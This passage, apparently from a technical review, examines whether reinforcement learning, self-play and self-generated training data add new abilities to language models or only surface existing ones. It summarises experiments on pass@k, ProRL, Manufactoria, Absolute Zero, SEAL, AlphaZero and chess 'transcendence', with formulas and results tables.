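$$\text{rank}\ \ge\ \text{width of the original}\times\frac{\text{depth of the target}}{\text{depth of the original}}$$

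Adapters of rank 256 could thus let an original network 4,096 units wide and 32 layers deep imitate any two-layer network of the same width or narrower. Adapters with a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) let a transformer match any other transformer of the same size.

So in principle an adapter can add abilities as well as bring out existing ones. Zeng and Lee's theorem holds even if the original network's weights are random and it has no abilities to bring out. But the guarantee requires a large adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 2,048 contains as many numbers as the matrix itself. The rank-1 adapters that do well in reinforcement learning are far smaller than those the theorem covers. Their success suggests that the changes involved are small compared with those needed to turn one network into an arbitrary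 other one, though a small change to the weights could still greatly affect what a model can do.

All of these theorems concern which networks or prompts exist. Training has to find them from limited data, usually by many small adjustments, and may find a different solution. Finzi and colleagues saw this with the rule 54 cellular automaton. Applying the rule repeatedly is a short, exact way to predict the final row, and a network can do it by writing out the intermediate rows. Below a certain amount of training compute, networks trained to write out those rows did worse than networks that predicted the final row directly, which seem to have learned a growing collection of rules of thumb about moving patterns. Above that amount, writing out the rows suddenly became the better method, probably because training had found the exact solution. Chen and colleagues report a more persistent failure,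 in which models can carry out a class of search procedures step by step but don't learn them from fine-tuning on written examples.

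## Experiments on whether further training adds abilities or surfaces them

The theorems about adapters show that further training could add abilities, but it takes experiments to find out whether it does. Most experiments so far use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They compare a fine-tuned variant with its starting model, usually on mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers.

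### How the training works

In each training step, the model writes several answers, say eight, to every problem in a batch, and the verifier scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the others to the same problem. In GRPO, the most common version, answer $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The algorithm makes answers with a positive weight more probable and answers with a negative weight less probable. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The slightly altered model then goes on to the next batch, for hundreds or thousands of steps.

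If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often this happens. If each answer is right with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains a useful mixture of right and wrong ones with probability

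$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

With eight answers, this is 99% when $p$ is one half, 8% when $p$ is one in a hundred, and zero when $p$ is zero. Under the basic method, the model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves. But the model changes as it trains, and practice on problems it can solve may enable it to solve others.

### The crossing curves

The best-known evidence for surfacing comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and variants of these that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The six mathematics tests ranged from school word problems to AIME, an American competition for strong school students. They also tested two pairs of models on programming and one on mathematics problems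 with pictures. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and plotted pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer in $k$ tries.

In all three areas, the variants were ahead with one try, sometimes by nearly 30 points, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a test of university-level science and mathematics, the 32-billion-weight starting model led its variant by about nine points at 128 tries.

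Yue and colleagues also followed one training run closely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
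| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps helped about equally on the training problems and the new ones, and barely reduced coverage, the share of problems the model could solve in 256 tries. After that, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the new ones, so most of the later gain was specific to problems the model had practised. Coverage of the new problems also fell by more than four points, so stopping early would have been better.

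The lists of solved problems also suggest that the variant's abilities were already in the starting model. The starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the variant solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the variant solved one that the starting model had not and failed four that it had solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model would have been likely to write the variant's answers, but they checked only two problems, which is very little support for the claim that *all* of the variant's reasoning was already there.

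Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, however, produced a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that beat its starting model at every value of $k$ after learning from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This fits the argument from information, since the distilled model had a source that its starting model lacked.

Yue and colleagues point to the number of possible outputs to explain why language models differ from AlphaZero, which learned far more than it started with. A game of Go played with random legal moves still ends with a winner, but random text almost never solves an equation. A language model therefore needs its earlier training to earn any reward at all, and that training also keeps its attempts close to what it already does.

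### Counting gains and losses

An average score can hide which problems a variant newly solves and which it no longer solves. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question. It mainly examines ProRL, a method that Mingjie Liu and colleagues published in 2025 as evidence that long reinforcement learning *can* expand what a model can solve. ProRL starts from a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights. It penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy and periodically replaces that copy with a newer one. These steps let training run much longer without the answers becoming uniform. Four of ProRL's developers also co-wrote the critical analysis, which makes it harder to dismiss as hostile to the method.

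Wu and colleagues tested the second version of the ProRL model and its starting model on about 3,400 questions, mostly with 1,000 to 16,000 tries per question. Both models solved 2,388 questions at least once. The ProRL variant solved 48 that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. All seven other variants also lost more questions than they gained, though the numbers were small for models with 14 billion weights (8 gained and 23 lost in one case).

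Some of this turnover is due to chance. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a question on each try, 1,000 tries will produce at least one success only 63% of the time, so two sets of 1,000 tries by the same model would disagree on nearly half of such questions. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, not a split of 175 to 48.

The results varied by task. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL answered 96% correctly at the first try and its starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. Training there surfaced an ability the starting model already had, which is still very useful. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one try, but with 1,024 tries ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, including a pattern puzzle and a larger graph-colouring task, ProRL stayed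 ahead up to the largest number of tries. Liu and colleagues were therefore right that long training can add abilities, but ProRL gained few and lost more on other tasks.

Wu and colleagues also trained one starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning variant did better with one try (41% against 36%), but with 256 tries it solved 55%, below the supervised variant's 67% and the starting model's 63%.

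### How a variant can lose what its starting model could do

A simple model of strategy choice explains these losses. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats a language model as first picking a strategy and then carrying it out. In an idealised limit, reinforcement learning keeps only the set $\mathcal S$ of strategies that the training problems favoured most, and leaves their relative proportions unchanged. If $\mathcal M$ is the set of strategies that work on a new problem, and $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities, the variant picks a working strategy with probability

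$$\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal S\cap\mathcal M)}{\pi_0(\mathcal S)}$$

Suppose the starting model tries algebra 50% of the time, case analysis 30% of the time and a diagram 20% of the time, and that training eliminates diagrams while keeping the ratio of the other two the same. If a problem can only be solved by case analysis, the variant's chance of choosing that strategy rises from 30% to 37.5%. If a problem needs a diagram, the chance of drawing one falls from 20% to zero, and more tries won't help. Real training never removes a strategy completely, but the example shows how one procedure can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 without adding or erasing any knowledge of how to carry out a strategy.

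### Training on tasks that start at zero

Most of the test problems in these studies were ones that the starting models could already solve in some number of tries, which leaves little room for training to add abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that the starting models never solved. They turned *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language. Because the language was new, no model's earlier training could have included it. A typical task asks for a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

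On one family of these tasks, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, as the formula for mixed groups predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit, so a program that passed six of ten test cases scored 0.6. This soon stopped helping, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct, but it gave the model a better starting point. When the researchers switched back to all-or-nothing scoring, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

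Each step involved 768 attempts, so the model made roughly 350,000 attempts in that long flat stretch. It eventually learned a method from the rare successes that worked for the whole family. For whole programs, the training added an ability in any practical sense. For smaller pieces, it looks more like surfacing, because partial credit lets the algorithm reward fragments that the model could already write.

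The recipe failed on a harder family from the same game, where partial credit rose a little but the model still wrote no fully correct programs. Practising on easier tasks first could replace partial credit, but only with the right kind of task. Pattern-matching exercises prepared the model for finding colour sequences, while exercises of similar difficulty that treated the tape as a binary number did not.

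Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It scored 70% to 85% on the kinds of scene it had practised. Its skill transferred well to slightly harder scenes, but it scored only in the single digits on the hardest. Its scores stayed near zero on scenes that needed a different idea, such as recognising that a ball will repeat the same path forever. *OMEGA (2025)* reports the same failure in mathematics, where reinforcement learning improved scores on the practised problem types, but scores on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

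### New skills from old ones

Most new abilities are probably combinations of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that can compute two functions separately can learn to apply one to the result of the other. In their artificial setting, reinforcement learning on combined problems taught this, but supervised fine-tuning did not. According to a summary of the paper, the variant's lead in pass@k shrank with more tries on easy problems but widened sharply on hard ones, whereas the lead would have to shrink and reverse for the curves to cross.

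Others have found narrower conditions. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had learned single steps of an unusual kind of arithmetic. Reinforcement learning extended their ability to chains of three to five parts if their earlier training had also included two-part examples. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the models could do every step. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, and nobody seems to have resolved the tension. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

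A higher score on combined problems doesn't prove that a model has learned to combine the parts. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part ones from 40% to 69% for a model with four billion weights, with gains at three larger sizes. If the three parts succeed or fail independently, a rise from 74% to 89% on each part would produce about the same improvement, so the model may just be making fewer mistakes on each part.

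By the same arithmetic, a model that manages each of two skills 80% of the time should manage both together roughly 64% of the time, if combining them takes no further skill. The bouncing-ball model scored 60% to 70% on unseen combinations such as a moving box with gravity, so combining the skills added almost no difficulty. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because program modules fit together easily. In *OMEGA*'s mathematics experiments, models often exceeded 69% on each skill, which would predict about 48% for the pair, yet in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed both. In those experiments, combining the skills was a separate ability that training on each skill didn't provide.

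In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × (5 + 6) = 33, and tracked the structure of the models' expressions during training. The models learned to solve games with more numbers than they had practised and used structures they had never seen in training. They mastered expressions made of two similar-sized parts before long nested ones, and continued to struggle with expressions nested on the right-hand side. This is good evidence that the models were reusing parts instead of recalling whole solutions, which pass@k alone would not have revealed.

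### Did the teacher or the training supply the ability?

Cai and colleagues targeted the problems that give no signal. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers to every training problem to find the current model's limits. They picked 20 to 43 problems near or just beyond those limits, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

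Across the five models, they count 538 cases in which a starting model failed all 256 tries, and report that 226 of these became solvable. The totals imply that the variants could no longer solve 38 others, so gains far outnumbered losses, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues saw.

The study doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, because Cai and colleagues report no run with the teacher's solutions alone and none with the same selection of problems but no teacher. A few dozen solutions can't contain much mathematics. However, the teacher had instructions to check its work halfway, try a second approach and confirm that the argument held together, and a model can pick up habits like these from a few examples. From the design, my best guess is that the teacher enabled the model to reach some right answers that reinforcement learning then made common.

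Some of the starting scores also seem too low. The eight-billion-weight DeepSeek model in the study solved only 17% of AIME 2024 within 256 tries, while Wu and colleagues measured 83% for a DeepSeek model less than a fifth of its size. Something in the test, perhaps a limit on answer length, probably kept the larger model's score below its real ability, and training may have taught it to work within that limit. The counts of unsolved problems are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published percentages imply 53, but the table lists 86. That model's starting scores are more believable, and its pass@256 still rose by 10 to 13 points on the two AIME tests, or three or four more problems solved out of 30 on each.

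### What changes inside the network

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a model's internal signals as well as its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those signals into thousands of features that each tend to respond to something recognisable. They trained a single autoencoder on the starting model and all its later versions together so that they could follow the same features across all of them.

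In short training runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, few features changed much. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around a final answer. Each answer therefore received two grades, a strict one that required the right number in the required format and a lenient one that ignored format. Training raised the strict score from 5% to 17.5% but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so most of the apparent gain came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read. Adding the strengthened features directly to the starting model's internal signals, with no training, produced about the same scores.

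They then took a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and collected 29 school mathematics problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries, the starting model solved all 29, and it solved 60% of them within four tries, so its successes were not rare. This is a clear case of training surfacing an ability the model already had, though on a small set of easy problems.

Longer training had a larger effect. When Du and colleagues continued training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 2,000 steps, its lenient score rose from 0.300 to 0.408. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, and better formatting can't explain it. But they measured the gain on single answers, without a matching pass@k test, and on a different model from the one with the 29 problems, so the training could still have surfaced an ability the model already had. The test also appears to have had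 120 problems, in which case the gain is 13 problems.

This effect apparently depends, at least in some cases, on rewarding correct answers. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes training on artificial logic problems that also improved general mathematics and science scores. The improvement disappeared when the reward was random or depended only on format.

### How far pass@k can be trusted

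Nearly all of this evidence rests on pass@k, which can count an answer as correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time, and almost always in 8,192. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model with more varied answers will get more right by luck. Reinforcement learning makes final answers less varied, as Wu and colleagues also measured, so part of the coverage that seems to be lost in training may have been lucky guesses.

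Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On the school word problems, the starting model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, and its variant to 23 of 25. On AIME, the starting model had one for five of six problems, and the variant for four. The same crossing appears in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though they could explain more of it in the comparisons with 8,192 tries, where Wu and colleagues checked only final answers.

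Multiple-choice tests are worse because models can guess the right answer. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions from a gene-editing forum and found that the curves crossed for a model with 1.5 billion weights but not for one with 7 billion. They suggest that larger models may learn more from this kind of training. With five options per question, though, random guessing succeeds within 20 tries 99% of the time, so the right-hand end of such a curve barely measures knowledge of genetics.

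The result also depends on how the experimenter samples. Yue and colleagues found that at high temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random, their starting model became incoherent while the trained variant stayed coherent. They used a low temperature that suited both. Prompts can matter even more. Du and colleagues found that giving a copy of their starting model a few worked examples in the prompt raised its score on school mathematics from 40% to 75%, nearly all of the gain from training, which produced a variant that scored 76%. On harder problems, the examples raised the score only from 36% to 45%, about a third of the gain from training, since the variant scored 61%.

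A model that fails every try may still have some chance of success. After 256 failures, that chance could be as high as 1.2% per try, and a model with that chance would very probably succeed at least once in another 1,000 tries.

An ability that takes 2,000 tries counts as one the model has only if something can pick out the successful try. A computer can check a graph colouring instantly, so the starting model in the ProRL comparison could deliver those solutions, though it would need many tries. No such checker exists for a legal opinion or a diagnosis, so one good answer among 2,000 is of no use. In those cases, a variant that is right the first time does something for a user that its starting model could not, even if pass@k shows no added ability.

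### When training adds and when it surfaces

The conflicting results are easier to reconcile with the training conditions side by side.

| Experiment | Starting point | Help beyond right-or-wrong scores | Outcome at many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, mathematics and code | Many problems solvable | None | Fewer solved |
| Wu and colleagues, ProRL | Many problems solvable | None, but much longer training | 48 gained, 175 lost |
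| Sun and colleagues, colour sequences | No successes in 128 tries | Partial credit | Nearly all solved |
| Sun and colleagues, harder family | No successes | Partial credit | None solved |
| Cai and colleagues, mathematics | Some problems unsolved in 256 tries | Teacher's solutions, chosen difficulty | More solved |

Further training mostly surfaces existing abilities when the starting model has already seen a lot of similar material and the only feedback is whether the final answer is right. It most clearly adds abilities on unfamiliar tasks where the model initially scores zero, provided that training includes some help, such as partial credit, related easier tasks or a few solutions from elsewhere. Long training was essential in the *Manufactoria* experiment, but it is not enough by itself. In ordinary mathematics, coverage mostly fell as the number of training steps increased.

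These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and most had far fewer. The leading developers train much larger models for much longer on many more kinds of task, so a failure to add abilities here doesn't show that their training also fails. A general model that fine-tunes a copy of itself should first measure how often the copy already succeeds at the task. If the success rate is a few per cent, training on right-or-wrong scores will probably make the ability reliable. If it is zero, ordinary training won't be enough, however long it runs, and the general model needs to find a way to score partial progress.

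## Experiments with models trained on their own output

In the experiments described so far, people supplied the practice problems, and sometimes a stronger model supplied solutions. A general model that makes a specialist without help must also produce the training material. Attempts at this have led to superhuman play in board games, modest gains in language models, and in some cases models that got steadily worse. The outcome depends mostly on whether anything removes the model's mistakes before it trains on them.

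### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the clearest success. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the game's outcome. Before each move, the program runs a search, using the rules to play out many continuations. The search concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions, but also tries some it has rarely explored. The program then computes new probabilities $\pi_a$ from how often the search tried each move. These are usually better than the network's own because they account for what happens several moves later.

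The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

The squared term brings the network's forecast closer to the actual result, and the sum brings its move probabilities closer to those of the search. Suppose the network gives a capture 60% and a quiet move 10%, but the search finds that the capture loses a piece two moves later and puts 80% on the quiet move. After training, the network favours the quiet move before any search. The next search can then look further ahead and produce better training targets, and the cycle repeats.

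*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a chess program that started from random weights and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match didn't compare them with equal computing resources.

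The same method also beat the champion program in shogi, which has about $10^{71}$ possible positions, compared with $10^{47}$ in chess. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. But only the method is general, because the researchers trained a separate network for each game, and each network is a new narrow model.

AlphaZero used no human games, but it needed three things from outside: the rules, which let its search simulate each move exactly, the result of every game, and a lot of computing power. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network. A language model can often get computing power and sometimes a check on whether its answer is correct, but it rarely has an exact simulator.

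### Sums that a model labels for itself

A model can sometimes improve by training on its own answers, without a search or a verifier, if the problems get harder slowly enough. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with 14 million weights on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. They wrote the numbers backwards, units first, so that the model could carry as it went. In each later round, they had the model answer 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, then trained it on its uncorrected answers and all the earlier data. The model was still adding almost perfectly when the sums reached 100 digits.

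This works because a model trained on sums of up to 16 digits can usually solve sums of 17, and training on those prepares it for 18. The model needs no more outside information, since the first two million sums are more than enough to determine the rules of addition. The training almost certainly adds a new ability rather than bringing out an existing one, because it is very unlikely that the original model could do 100-digit sums even occasionally.

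Small errors could easily ruin the process. If the model lost 1% of its accuracy with every extra digit, its accuracy would fall to 43% after 84 rounds. Something like this happened when the researchers wrote sums in the usual order, which is harder because the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from all the others. A model that started with 10-digit sums began to deteriorate within a few rounds. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche, because wrong answers in one round produce more wrong answers in the next.

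Two filters stopped the avalanche of errors without using the correct answers. The model's wrong answers were mostly too short because it had dropped digits, so one filter discarded answers clearly shorter than the longest in the same batch. This kept accuracy above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits.

The other filter is a vote. For multiplication, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. When multiplying five-digit numbers by six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. A long product has millions of possible wrong answers, so models that make independent mistakes rarely agree on one. With both filters, models that began with five-digit numbers could multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. Without any filter,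 their accuracy on six-digit numbers was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

Voting also kept training stable when the models looked for paths through mazes, where it worked about as well as a program that checked the paths. Agreement between sibling models can therefore replace a verifier, provided their mistakes differ. When the researchers planted errors, realistic ones such as dropped digits did more damage than random numbers. The models could tolerate a fair number of bad examples, especially in later rounds, but they memorised their old mistakes instead of correcting them.

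The researchers still supplied the problems and decided how fast the difficulty should rise. Setting that pace is easy for addition, where difficulty is the number of digits, but how to do it is much less clear for most work. The method also needs a model that can already solve problems slightly harder than those it was trained on. Models trained to multiply without writing out their working did not meet this condition, since they did poorly on problems longer than those in their training.

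### Exercises that a model sets for itself

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write problems as well as solve them. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then predicts the output from the program and input, or finds an input that gives a certain output. In a third kind of exercise, it writes a program that fits a set of examples. The computer checks each answer by running code, so the check is exact even though no person wrote the exercises.

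The model also earns a reward for setting useful exercises. If it solves an exercise in a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward for having proposed it is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An exercise earns 0.875 if the model solves it one time in eight, and zero if the model always or never solves it. This keeps the exercises near the limit of what the model can do, where right-or-wrong scores are informative. However, when the researchers trained the model only to solve exercises and not to set them, its average score fell by just 1.4 points.

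Zhao and colleagues report that their best model beat every comparable model trained on curated problems, by 1.8 points overall. Their model started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in code, whereas the next-best model started from the ordinary version. Comparisons between models with the same starting point are more mixed.

| Starting model and further training | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
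|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same, 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| The same, exercises it set itself | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same, 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| The same, exercises it set itself | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Curated mathematics problems worked better than self-set exercises for the ordinary model. Self-set exercises worked much better than curated coding problems for the coding model, mostly because they led to higher scores in mathematics, which neither kind of training contained. The ordinary model also lost about two points on one of the three coding tests.

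Much of the gain may come from surfacing abilities the model already had. The ordinary model's final score was 46.8, almost the same as the 46.7 scored by the version Qwen's developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues found larger gains in larger coding models, from 5.7 points with three billion weights to 13.2 with 14 billion. But the largest model started out worse at mathematics than the one with seven billion, which suggests that the tests understated its ability before training. All the scores come from single answers, so they don't show whether the starting models would have caught up with the trained ones if given more tries.

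In a simpler method, people write the problems and the model writes only the solutions. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma models solve school mathematics problems, discarded the solutions with wrong final answers, and trained the models on the rest. After four rounds, the share of problems that the model with two billion weights solved in one try had risen from 41.9% to 57.6%. The share it solved at least once in 20 tries rose from 76.0% to 83.2%, and nearly all of that gain came in the first round. The later rounds made the model more reliable but hardly increased the number of problems it could solve at all.

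Training the same model on 6,000 human-written solutions raised its score with one try to only 44.0%, a smaller gain in reliability than its own solutions produced. Coverage improved slightly more, with the score with 20 tries rising to 85.6%, the highest of any version. This would be expected if human solutions contain some methods that the model rarely or never uses. However, the gap in coverage is only 12 questions out of 500, and the test required an exact format, so part of every gain may come from learning that format.

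### Several specialists from one model

In some subjects, answers can't be checked the way code can be checked by running it. In *Self-Specialization*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave general models a few worked examples from biomedicine or finance and asked them to write more questions and answers of the same kind. They then fine-tuned each model on the examples it had written. The resulting specialists far outperformed their starting models and even some larger general ones.

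Kang, Karlinsky and colleagues (2025) extended this to a set of specialists in *Self-MoE*. They gave Gemma-7B about 100 examples each of knowledge questions, reasoning, mathematics and coding. For each subject, the model wrote 5,000 examples, and the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on them. They then trained a router, a small added layer that selects which adapter to use for each token. The adapters and router together made the model about 1% larger.

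| Version | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 58.4 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 47.8 |
| Knowledge specialist | 64.0 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning specialist | 60.1 | 60.2 | 41.0 | 28.7 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics specialist | 59.3 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 51.1 |
| Coding specialist | 57.2 | 57.2 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 49.4 |
| One adapter trained on everything | 62.6 | 57.6 | 53.5 | 36.0 | 52.4 |
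| Four specialists with a router | 65.6 | 61.1 | 52.5 | 37.8 | 54.3 |

Every specialist improved at its own subject, but specialising could reduce performance in others. The knowledge specialist gained 5.6 points in knowledge and lost 14.4 in reasoning. The router avoided these losses, and the combined system beat each specialist even in that specialist's own subject.

Only 1.9 points of the combined system's 6.5-point lead over Gemma-7B came from splitting the work among several specialists. A single adapter trained on the same 20,000 examples, with the same number of weights in use at a time, gained 4.6 points. With four other starting models, splitting added between 0.4 and 5.8 points. Splitting also prevented a loss on seven tests that played no part in the training, two of them on mathematics and coding. The single adapter lowered Gemma-7B's average on these tests from 50.4 to 47.7,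 while the combined system scored 50.6.

The self-written examples helped even though nobody removed the wrong answers from them. The human examples partly explain this, because they showed the model what each kind of task looks like. But training on the human examples alone raised the average only to 48.4, and adding more self-written examples kept raising it. Most likely, the model already had the abilities, and training on thousands of examples made it use them more consistently. This remains a guess, because Kang and colleagues tested only how well the models answered, not how many problems the starting model could solve with repeated tries.

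### A model that writes its own study notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that teaches a model to write text for its own further training. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. Training an adapter on the passage and the list produces a variant of the model, which then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The lists that lead to the best variants become training examples for the next round, so the model learns to write lists that are easy to learn from.

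The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Notes written by the untrained model raised it to 39.7%, and notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of learning to write notes, the small model's own notes raised it to 47.0%. When one variant was trained on 200 passages at once, the small model's notes had a larger lead over GPT-4.1's, at 43.8% to 39.4%.

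The passages supplied the facts from outside the model. SEAL got more of those facts into the weights, and it also needed questions with known answers to judge the notes. Qwen2.5-7B could understand the passages well when they were in its prompt, so for a few documents it would be simpler to put the text in a copy's prompt. Fine-tuning makes more sense when there is too much text for the prompt or when the same material will be useful many times.

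SEAL's variants also forget earlier material. When one model learned a series of passages, each new passage worsened its answers about the previous ones. Evaluating notes takes a lot of computing, because each set requires fine-tuning and testing a variant, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five sets of notes per passage require 500 trials, or roughly four to six hours of computing.

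Zweiger and colleagues also had a model choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Llama-3.2-1B, which solved none of the puzzles when given only examples in its prompt, succeeded in 20% of trials when it chose the settings without practice and in 72.5% after learning how to choose them. Settings chosen by people gave 100%. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them after the right training.

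*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) rebuilds the method with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and notes that the method is still narrow. In principle, a model could write any program to improve itself, including one that changes its tools or the software around it. In both studies, the model supplies only training data and settings, and people set the rest of the procedure in advance.

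### How a student can beat its teachers

A model trained only to imitate can outperform everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only on online chess games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

The chess models surpassed the players they learned from by cancelling out those players' mistakes. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six weaker moves, each 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies will also find the best move 40% of the time, but if it always plays its most probable move, it will find the best one every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their basic setting, a model that only reproduces its teachers' frequencies can't beat the best of them.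 Their chess models surpassed their teachers only at low temperature, which makes a model stick to its most probable choices.

A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers found that these players' moves varied less and suggest this left fewer differing mistakes to cancel out. If most players make the same mistake, it becomes the most probable move, and a model at low temperature plays it every time. The researchers also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

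A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025), trained models on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, but a model trained on text from 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones. When experts shared misconceptions, the model could still do well if they wrote mainly about subjects they knew, because those who were right about a fact then mentioned it more often than those who were wrong. A model might also combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could.

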